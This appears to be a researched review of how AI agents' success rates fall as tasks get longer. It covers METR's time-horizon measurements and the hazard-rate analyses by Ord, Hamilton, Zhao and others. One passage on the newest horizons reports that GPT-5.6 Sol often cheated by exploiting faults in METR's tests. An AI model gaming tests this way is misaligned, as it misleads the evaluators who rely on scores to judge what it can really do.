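Much of the evidence on how agents perform on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Several researchers have used its results to estimate whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays level as tasks get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon because it is hard to tell from ordinary test scores what a model can do in practice. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.

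METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

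Next, the agent attempts each task six times in separate runs, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by *β* each time the task length doubles. If *β* is 0.58, each doubling cuts the odds by 44%, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 36% of the time on two-hour tasks and 24% on four-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%.

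The horizontal axis of this curve shows how long different tasks take humans, not how long an agent has been working on one of them. METR warns against reading a time horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone.

Like GPT-5, the models METR has tested typically pass or fail a given task consistently. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that an agent's runs at the same task would all have the same result about 60% of the time if each run succeeded or failed independently, with the chance of success given by the fitted curve. In METR's data, the runs all had the same result 83% of the time. The horizon therefore depends more on which tasks an agent can do than on how reliably it does them.

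### The newest horizons

Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, reached 59 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

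The 12-hour estimate has an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the suite. METR (2026) had recently doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but there were still only 31, and it had timed people on just five of them. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the tests so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

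In November, METR published new measurements from a task suite that now includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of seven months.

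These figures apply to work that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI has found that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

The growth of time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times as uncertain and recalculated the results. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

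Equal steps along the axis also don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

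### A constant risk of failure

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that the agent has to get all of them right, and that every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. An agent with a one-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour's worth of work, a 50% chance of getting through the second, and so a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. In general, if *h* is the 50% horizon,

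*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*. Success halves with each further horizon length, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This answers a natural question about horizons, namely why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same for Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

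The formula also gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 32%, given the noise in the data. He judged that the formula fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

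Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents failed a task if they got any one part of it wrong, and that they were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The people METR timed did not fit the formula. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so they should have completed only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But he pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person's hazard were constant.

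### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use for risks that change over time. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the across-task shape *κ*:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−ln 2 · (*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

Success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, whatever the value of *κ*. When *κ* is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard is proportional to *t*^(*κ* − 1), so each doubling of length multiplies it by 2^(*κ* − 1). The hazard falls with length when *κ* is below 1 and rises when *κ* is above 1.

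A falling hazard of this kind has the same mathematical form as factory learning curves, with 1 − *κ* in place of the exponent *b*. A *κ* of 0.68 would correspond to Wright's 20% fall per doubling.

Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.37 for people, so their hazard fell by about 35% per doubling. For leading models, it was between 0.6 (a 24% fall) and 0.9 (a 7% fall).

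More capable models had a much lower hazard at every length, but *κ*, which describes how the hazard varies with length, showed no clear relation to capability. In February, after METR released new data, Hamilton estimated that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached roughly the human level of hazard, but that *κ* was still lower for people.

He advised caution about these estimates, particularly for older models that failed almost every task. The level of risk and its shape are hard to separate statistically, since a change in one can partly offset a change in the other.

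Hamilton interpreted the values of *κ* below 1 as a sign that models "get better over time". But METR records only whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so his estimates compare separate tasks of different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can push *κ* below 1 by itself. Hamilton wrote of "task time/difficulty" because longer tasks in METR's data are generally also harder.

### An agent with a one-hour horizon

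Suppose three workers succeed half the time on one-hour tasks and differ only in *κ*. The first has the constant hazard of Ord's model, the second has a *κ* typical of AI agents, and the third has the *κ* Hamilton estimated for people.

| *κ* | Change in hazard per doubling of length | Success on 1-minute tasks | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | Length at which success is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
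| 1 | none | 99% | 84% | 50% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 | −24% | 94% | 74% | 50% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 | −35% | 86% | 66% | 50% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

On the eight-hour task, the worker with the human value succeeds more than twice as often as the typical agent, and more than 50 times as often as the worker with the constant hazard. On short tasks the order is reversed, because with the horizon fixed, a hazard that is lower for long tasks has to be higher for short ones. A low *κ* therefore helps an employer who has day-long projects and can discard failures, but hurts one who has thousands of small jobs that all have to be right.

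No real task takes as little as 0.04 seconds, so a person on this curve would never be 99% reliable at anything. They would also fail one-minute tasks about 14% of the time. Some of METR's human testers may have failed easy tasks through carelessness or misread instructions, but these predictions are also a reason to distrust the curve at task lengths far from the horizon.

### Ord's change of mind

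In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and gave up the constant hazard. He was convinced because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull curve includes his constant-hazard curve as a special case and so can always fit at least as well.

That consistency is good evidence that the constant-hazard formula is wrong for METR's suite. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, or about what happens inside a task. The models were all tested on the same tasks, so any peculiarity of those tasks would tend to push all the estimates in the same direction.

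Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low *κ* produces this kind of gap. When *κ* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon; when *κ* is 0.37, it is only about 5%. Ord had seen Hamilton's preliminary results before METR added the data for Opus 4.5, and was "quite sure" that the model's *κ* would be close to the human value. Instead, its *κ* was similar to that of other agents, while its level of risk resembled people's.

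Ord couldn't explain this, but suspected that there was too little data on any one model. The uncertainty is large even with METR's enlarged suite, where the upper limit for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 2.3 times the estimate. The gap that led Ord to expect a low *κ* may therefore have been partly due to measurement error.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's curve, the log-logistic, also has two adjustable numbers. Hamilton compared it with the Weibull curve on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. A further analysis that combined the models slightly favoured METR's. The hazard falls for long tasks under both curves.

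It matters a great deal for high reliability. Take a Weibull curve with a one-hour horizon and a *κ* of 0.6, and the log-logistic curve from the earlier example, which has the same horizon and nearly the same slope there:

| Task length | Success, Weibull | Success, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 24% |
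| 8 hours | 9% | 15% |

Between 15 minutes and two hours, the Weibull and log-logistic curves are never more than about two percentage points apart, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred tasks. But the 99% horizon is about 3 seconds on the Weibull curve and about 15 seconds on the log-logistic one.

The gap appears because the log-logistic agent's failure rate falls faster than this Weibull agent's as tasks get shorter. To cut the failure rate from 10% to 1%, the Weibull agent would need tasks roughly 50 times shorter, while the log-logistic agent would need them only about 17 times shorter. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate widens the gap again.

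Curves fitted separately to real results can differ more than these two do. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one, and Hamilton gives ratios of ten and a hundred at the highest levels of reliability. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

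More data could settle the matter, but Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are very rare. METR does not publish a 99% horizon for similar reasons. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In a suite of 228 tasks, three impossible ones would keep even a perfect agent below 99%.

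METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have had almost identical doubling times. Hamilton's results are consistent with this. If *κ* stays the same from one model to the next, the 99% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double in the same time. The data don't establish how large that fraction is.

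## What task-length curves can and cannot show about errors within a task

Hamilton found a *κ* below 1 for every model in METR's data, and Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates fall "as the task goes on". If so, agents become more reliable during a task. But Hamilton estimated *κ* by comparing short tasks with long ones, so it doesn't directly measure how the second hour of a task compares with the first.

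### A falling hazard without any improvement

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 failures per hour of human time, and the other half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1. Suppose also that nobody can tell the two kinds apart by their length. The agent then finishes a task of *t* hours with probability *e*^(−2*t*) if it is hard and *e*^(−0.1*t*) if it is easy.

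| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks | Hard tasks' share of successes | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 95% | 66% | 28% | 0.63 |
| 1 hour | 14% | 90% | 52% | 13% | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 2% | 82% | 42% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 67% | 34% | 0.05% | 0.10 |

The apparent hazard is the average of 2 and 0.1, weighted by each kind of task's share of the successes. It falls by 87% in two hours, although each task's hazard stays constant.

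When someone follows a fixed set of tasks over time, the average hazard falls because the hard tasks drop out. METR's data contain no such set, since the two-hour tasks are different tasks from the one-hour ones, but the arithmetic is the same. Almost every success at two hours comes from an easy task, so beyond that length the overall success rate declines as slowly as the rate for easy tasks. Fitting Hamilton's curve to the one-hour and two-hour success rates in this example would give a *κ* of about 0.41, close to his estimate for people, which would imply that the hazard falls by a third with each doubling of length.

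A group's observed risk can fall over time even if no member's risk does. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, pointed out that released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each person's risk may decline, or there may be two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", whose risks never change. In their worked example, 80% of people have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01, so the observed hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the higher-risk people reoffend. Similarly, if a batch of machines includes some defective ones, its breakdown rate can fall at first even while the risk for every sound machine is rising.

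Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. METR fits a separate curve for each model, so differences in ability between models can't make the hazard rate falsely appear to fall, but differences between tasks can. If some tasks are easier than others per minute of human time, the average hazard rate could appear to fall even if the rate within each task were constant. Ord did not mention this again nine months later, when he accepted Hamilton's result.

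METR's tasks do differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at the same task have the same result much more often than the task's length would predict, so tasks of equal length can't all be equally hard for it. In their model, some tasks can be harder than others for every agent, and a particular agent can do unexpectedly well or badly on a particular task. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calculated that METR's 80% horizons overstate what agents can do at that level of reliability by about a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length.

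### The across-task shape is a lower limit

Zhao worked out how much a task-length curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = exp(−*Z* · (*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *k* is the within-task shape. The hazard falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The number *s* sets the general level of risk, and *Z* multiplies the risk of one particular task, so harder tasks have a larger *Z*. Mortality researchers call *Z* "frailty". Nobody observes it directly, but it is the same in every run of a task. The observed curve is the average of *p* over all tasks of each length.

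Zhao proved that a Weibull curve with across-task shape *κ* can arise from any *k* greater than or equal to *κ*, but not from a smaller one. For example, if an agent's *κ* is 0.6, its hazard might fall by 24% with each doubling of time (*k* = 0.6), but only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Its hazard might instead be constant (*k* = 1) if those tasks vary in difficulty, or double with each doubling of time (*k* = 2) if they vary even more. All three cases produce the same curve, so adding thousands more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help to tell them apart.

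Hidden differences in difficulty always make the average hazard fall faster, or rise more slowly, than the hazard within individual tasks. A *κ* above 1 would therefore have been evidence that the hazard rises within tasks, but no value of *κ* can be evidence that it falls.

The log-logistic curve that METR itself uses has the same limitation, and there is a quick way to check what it allows. From the formula for horizons that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions, one can compare a model's 80% horizon with its 50% horizon:

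- If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.
- If it is exactly a quarter, the hazard could be constant or rising.
- If it is more than a quarter, the hazard must be rising.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes are almost exactly on the boundary. For o3 and GPT-5, Zhao's estimates from METR's older data imply ratios of about 27% and 29%, which only a rising hazard would fit. In the newer data, their ratios are about 22% and 17%, which all three would fit. The check is only as reliable as the fitted curve, and for these models the result changed with the set of tasks METR used.

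### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which provides the missing information. In the two-group example, an agent that attempts a one-hour task twice succeeds both times in about 2% of cases if the task is hard and 82% if it is easy, or 42% on average. Its success rate on a single attempt at a two-hour task is also 42%. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk of failure as one two-hour run. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average.

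If the hazard rises during a task, one two-hour run is riskier than two one-hour runs, and the single task with the matching risk is shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the match is at 2^(1/*k*) times the original length:

| *k* | Hazard within a task | Single task as risky as two one-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 4 hours |
| 1 | Constant | 2 hours |
| 2 | Rises | 1 hour 25 minutes |

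A researcher can find the matching length and calculate *k* from how often one run succeeds at each length and how often two runs both succeed. The direction of the trend doesn't depend on the Weibull formula, because the matching task is at least twice as long if a task's average hazard never rises.

Zhao compares agents that share one success curve but differ in *k*. At their common 50% horizon, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if *k* is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. A slowly falling hazard (*k* = 0.8) and a constant one (*k* = 1) differ by only three percentage points, so telling them apart requires an accurate count of how often runs agree.

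### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's individual runs, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The analysis included 33 models from the older release and 20 from the newer. The two releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between their results isn't independent confirmation.

Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in 626 usable estimates, which came from repeating the calculation for different models, selections of tasks and weightings. None of the 95% intervals for *k* lay entirely below 1. Many of the intervals were wide, however, so the results don't rule out a falling hazard.

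For the leading models, which Zhao defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely above 1. That would mean a rising hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord inferred. But the number of such models depends on which runs and tasks go into the calculation:

| Data used | Leading models with *k* clearly above 1, older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
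| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is the most worrying because, on tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models in the newer release had a clearly rising hazard. This may be partly because there are fewer such tasks, which widens the intervals. Zhao also suggests that errors in the human times, or differences between the kinds of task METR timed and those it estimated, could contribute, but could not confirm either.

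The estimates are rough. GPT-5's *k* is about 3.7 in the older release, which implies that its hazard grows more than sixfold with each doubling of time, and about 2.2 in the newer release, which implies that the hazard slightly more than doubles.

Runs that start together in a batch can fail together, for instance when they share faulty equipment. This makes runs agree more often, which the method wrongly counts as evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because in simulations the test detected a modest correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. Random errors in the recorded human times would instead make a rising hazard harder to find.

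Zhao cites an analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría that produced similar numbers. It measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the measured ratio corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6.

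An anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a closely related conclusion, according to Zhao. It makes fewer assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and its corrected shapes are also above 1. But the paper also identifies one way such estimates can go wrong. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but twice as high throughout a task that is twice as long. The calculation then gives a shape of 2, even though the agent never gets worse during any task.

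### The prefix assumption

*k* describes what happens during a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended after them. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It can't be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. What happened in the long tasks could be either of these:

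| First 24 steps of the long task | Still correct after 24 steps | Correct after 48 steps | Fail in the first half | Of the rest, fail in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as in the short task | 90% | 60% | 10% | 33% |
| Harder than in the short task | 70% | 60% | 30% | 14% |

In the first row, the agent becomes less reliable as it works, and in the second it becomes more reliable. The final results are 90% and 60% in both rows, so they can't show which happened.

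Zhao proved that this problem is general. As long as making a task longer never makes it easier to complete, some account in which the prefix assumption holds will always fit the final results exactly. Better statistics can't distinguish that account from one in which the assumption fails, because both predict the same data. Final results can refute the assumption only in special cases, such as when agents succeed more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

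The assumption could easily fail for agents. A project that takes a person eight hours may come with longer instructions or a larger program than a one-hour project, and the agent has to handle these from the start. Zhao leaves open how often this happens in real agent tests.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments with a simple arithmetic task. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the previous result by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. Starting from 3, with 2 and 1 as the first entries, the first answer is 7. The results stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic doesn't get harder. The 24-step version of a problem is the first half of the 48-step version.

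Three of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao fixed the design and main tests before seeing the results but did not file the plans with an outside registry, so only Zhao's own records show when they were made.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. It did worse in the longer version on 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18. In the two later experiments with this model, the gap was between 9.5 and 14 points. For gpt-oss-20b, Zhao compared the first 48 steps of 48-step and 96-step tasks, because 24 steps were too easy, and found a gap of 31.5 points.

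The extra failures were spread unevenly across the steps. In one of the Qwen3-8B experiments, the first six steps were as easy in the long task as in the short one. But of the runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% went wrong in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more answers. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhao added versions with 48-entry lists in which the model had to give only the first 24 answers. These versions needed an extra sentence telling the model to stop there, so Zhao also measured the effect of that sentence.

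| Contribution to the gap, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More answers requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists account for all of the gap on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few to bring it near the limit of the model's context window. It is less clear why they had such a large effect. The model might have lost its place in the lists, but it also wrote 42% more text when they were longer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

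The figure for requesting more answers is less certain. On Qwen3-8B it was too small to distinguish from zero, though an earlier experiment had found an effect of 3.7 points. On gpt-oss-20b, part of the figure came from 69 runs of the longest task that Zhao counted as failures because they gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct up to step 48, the total gap would still have been at least 22.8 points.

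### Rising errors within a run

Zhao scored every step, so the experiments also provide direct evidence about the trend within a run. If a problem's average hazard doesn't rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell short of this minimum by an average of 50 to 63 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, the equivalent shortfall over 96 steps was 13 points. This test compares two moments in the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. It shows that errors came faster in the second half on at least some problems, though not necessarily on most.

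The later steps weren't harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to that of a fresh 24-step task. In each group of six steps, 1.4% to 4.6% of the runs that were still correct went wrong. The new task had shorter lists and also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so we can't tell from this experiment which change helped. Restarting also required someone to know the correct value at step 24. Separately, a model's own earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely.

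Zhao then analysed the arithmetic results using only the final outcomes, which are all that is available for METR's tasks. In the first experiment this gave a *k* of about 7.4, compared with about 3.8 when Zhao followed the same kind of runs step by step. The hazard did rise, but the final outcomes made the rise look steeper than it was, because the longer tasks were harder from an earlier point. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, the leading models' true *k* is lower than the reanalysis suggests and might not be above 1.

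### Do the results apply to larger models and real agents?

Arithmetic chains differ greatly from the work agents do. The model writes a single response without tools and gets no feedback when a step is wrong. One wrong value ruins the run, whereas a coding agent may see a failed test and fix the bug. The steps are also nearly identical, and nobody knows how to convert "24 more steps" into human time. Even within this task, error rates varied between problem sets. On steps 19 to 24 of the short version, Qwen3-8B's failure rate was 1.8% on one set and 5.4% on another.

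The prefix assumption also seems doubtful for larger models. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) combined several questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three into one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so an error on one could not carry over to the next. With ten difficult science questions in the prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each fell by about seven percentage points, and smaller models' accuracy fell more.

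Li and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter reasoning. The models wrote less about each question as the number of questions in a prompt grew. Reasoning per question typically shrank roughly in proportion to *n*^(−0.54), where *n* is the number of questions, so a question in a group of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it would have had alone. That was still enough for easy questions, and most of the new errors were on questions that needed long reasoning. Lack of space wasn't the cause, as most responses used less than a quarter of the context window.

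The same explanation doesn't fit Zhao's arithmetic chains, where Qwen3-8B wrote 195 tokens per step in the longer task and 144 in the shorter one. There may be several reasons why a step becomes harder in a longer task. The effect on the strongest models can also be small. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 six questions at a time, without selecting those it reliably solved, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7%. Answering ten questions in one prompt is also different from working as an agent.

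### What a benchmark would have to record

Tests of agents could settle whether errors rise or fall within a task if they recorded more than the final result. Many tests already repeat runs. Zhao recommends choosing one or more checkpoints beforehand, recording which runs reach them without errors, and building tasks of different lengths that start the same way.

| What the benchmark records | What researchers can learn about errors within a task |
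|---|---|
| One final result per task | Only a lower limit on *k* |
| Final results of several runs per task | *k*, if the prefix assumption holds |
| Several runs, each checked halfway and at the end | Whether errors speed up during tasks of that length |
| The same checkpoint, in short and long versions of a task | Whether the early steps are harder in the longer version |

The first two rows also assume that difficulty per minute doesn't change with length.

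The comparison is most precise when agents get both versions of the same task, but this isn't essential. Zhao randomly split the 100 problems from an experiment in half, then used the short versions of one half and the long versions of the other. The effect was still detectable in all 200 random splits in one experiment and in 76% of them in another.

Checkpoints are harder to define for agents than for arithmetic. An agent may make a mistake before the checkpoint and correct it later, so the test has to examine the work the agent has produced rather than whether it made any mistake. For a software project, one version of the task might ask for two new features and another for the same two followed by three more, starting from the same code. The benchmark would test the first two features at the same stage in both versions. A third version could describe all five features but ask only for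 the first two, which would separate the effect of longer instructions from the effect of more work.

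## How earlier errors and long histories affect later steps

An agent chooses each step by reading the record of its run, which includes its own mistakes. A mistake can do harm because later steps reuse its result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, gives missing filters as an example. If an agent forgets to exclude cancelled orders from a sales table, every total it later calculates from that table is wrong, even if it makes no further mistakes. A mistake may also make new mistakes more likely, and the error rate per step rises only in this second case.

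Earlier errors could lead a language model to make more errors because training teaches it to continue a text in the most likely way. A few correct examples in a prompt improve a model's answers, since the most likely continuation is another correct answer. After a series of wrong answers, the most likely continuation may be another wrong one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect self-conditioning.

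### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a plan when the task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave it a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each step the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A step counted as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

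In one experiment, seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 steps without an error in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have done so in 86%. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, but accuracy on individual steps fell as the runs went on.

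To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at step 100. If the record had no errors, any decline had to come from its length. Smaller models did decline, but very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed close to perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at step 100 fell, even in the very large models. Larger size therefore largely prevented the decline caused by length over 100 steps, but not the decline caused by errors.

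When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Ordinary models told to work step by step still got worse. This may be because developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers rather than likely text. Leaving the models' earlier reasoning out of the record may also have contributed.

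This result doesn't settle the matter for agents, even though most leading ones now reason before they act. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If they recalculated the total from the original words each time, earlier wrong answers couldn't have affected later ones. An agent halfway through a software project can't rebuild everything at every step, so it has to rely on some of its earlier work.

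Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while very large models that answered without reasoning first managed no more than six. If every addition were equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions.

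Other remedies were less successful:

- **Self-verification.** The researchers told models to check the previous total at each step and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- **Majority voting.** Taking the most common of many direct answers brought only a marginal gain, even when the answers together used as much text as step-by-step reasoning.
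- **A sliding window.** Keeping only the most recent steps in the record let Gemma3 12B continue for much longer, and shorter windows worked better. But this suits a running sum unusually well, because the latest total is all the model needs.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in a simulated household. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough, since an agent may also repeat itself for lack of a better approach.

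### Errors, length and the number of items

Wang, An and colleagues (*The Cost of Failure*, 2026) separated the effect of errors from the effect of a longer history in the same simulated household, ALFWorld, where an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. They paused runs by Qwen3-8B a quarter or half of the way through, inserted either failed commands with their error messages or neutral text of the same length, and let the agent continue. The failed commands had changed nothing in the household, so the two conditions differed only in the text added to the agent's history.

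| Exchanges inserted | Fall in success, failed commands | Fall in success, neutral text | Extra fall due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3–4.7 points | 0.9–2.3 points | 2.0–3.8 points |
| 2 | 5.7–6.0 points | 3.0–3.8 points | 1.9–3.0 points |
| 3 | 8.2–8.8 points | 5.6–5.9 points | 2.6–2.9 points |

After three insertions, the added text accounted for about two-thirds of the damage. The errors caused extra harm, but that harm didn't clearly grow with the number of errors.

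It was also small compared with the gap in natural runs, where Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed command and 8.2% of runs with at least one. Much of that 32-point gap probably arises because hard tasks cause both failed commands and failed runs, although natural runs may also contain many more than three errors. The same caution applies to GPT-5.1, whose corresponding success rates were 80.5% and 33.3%.

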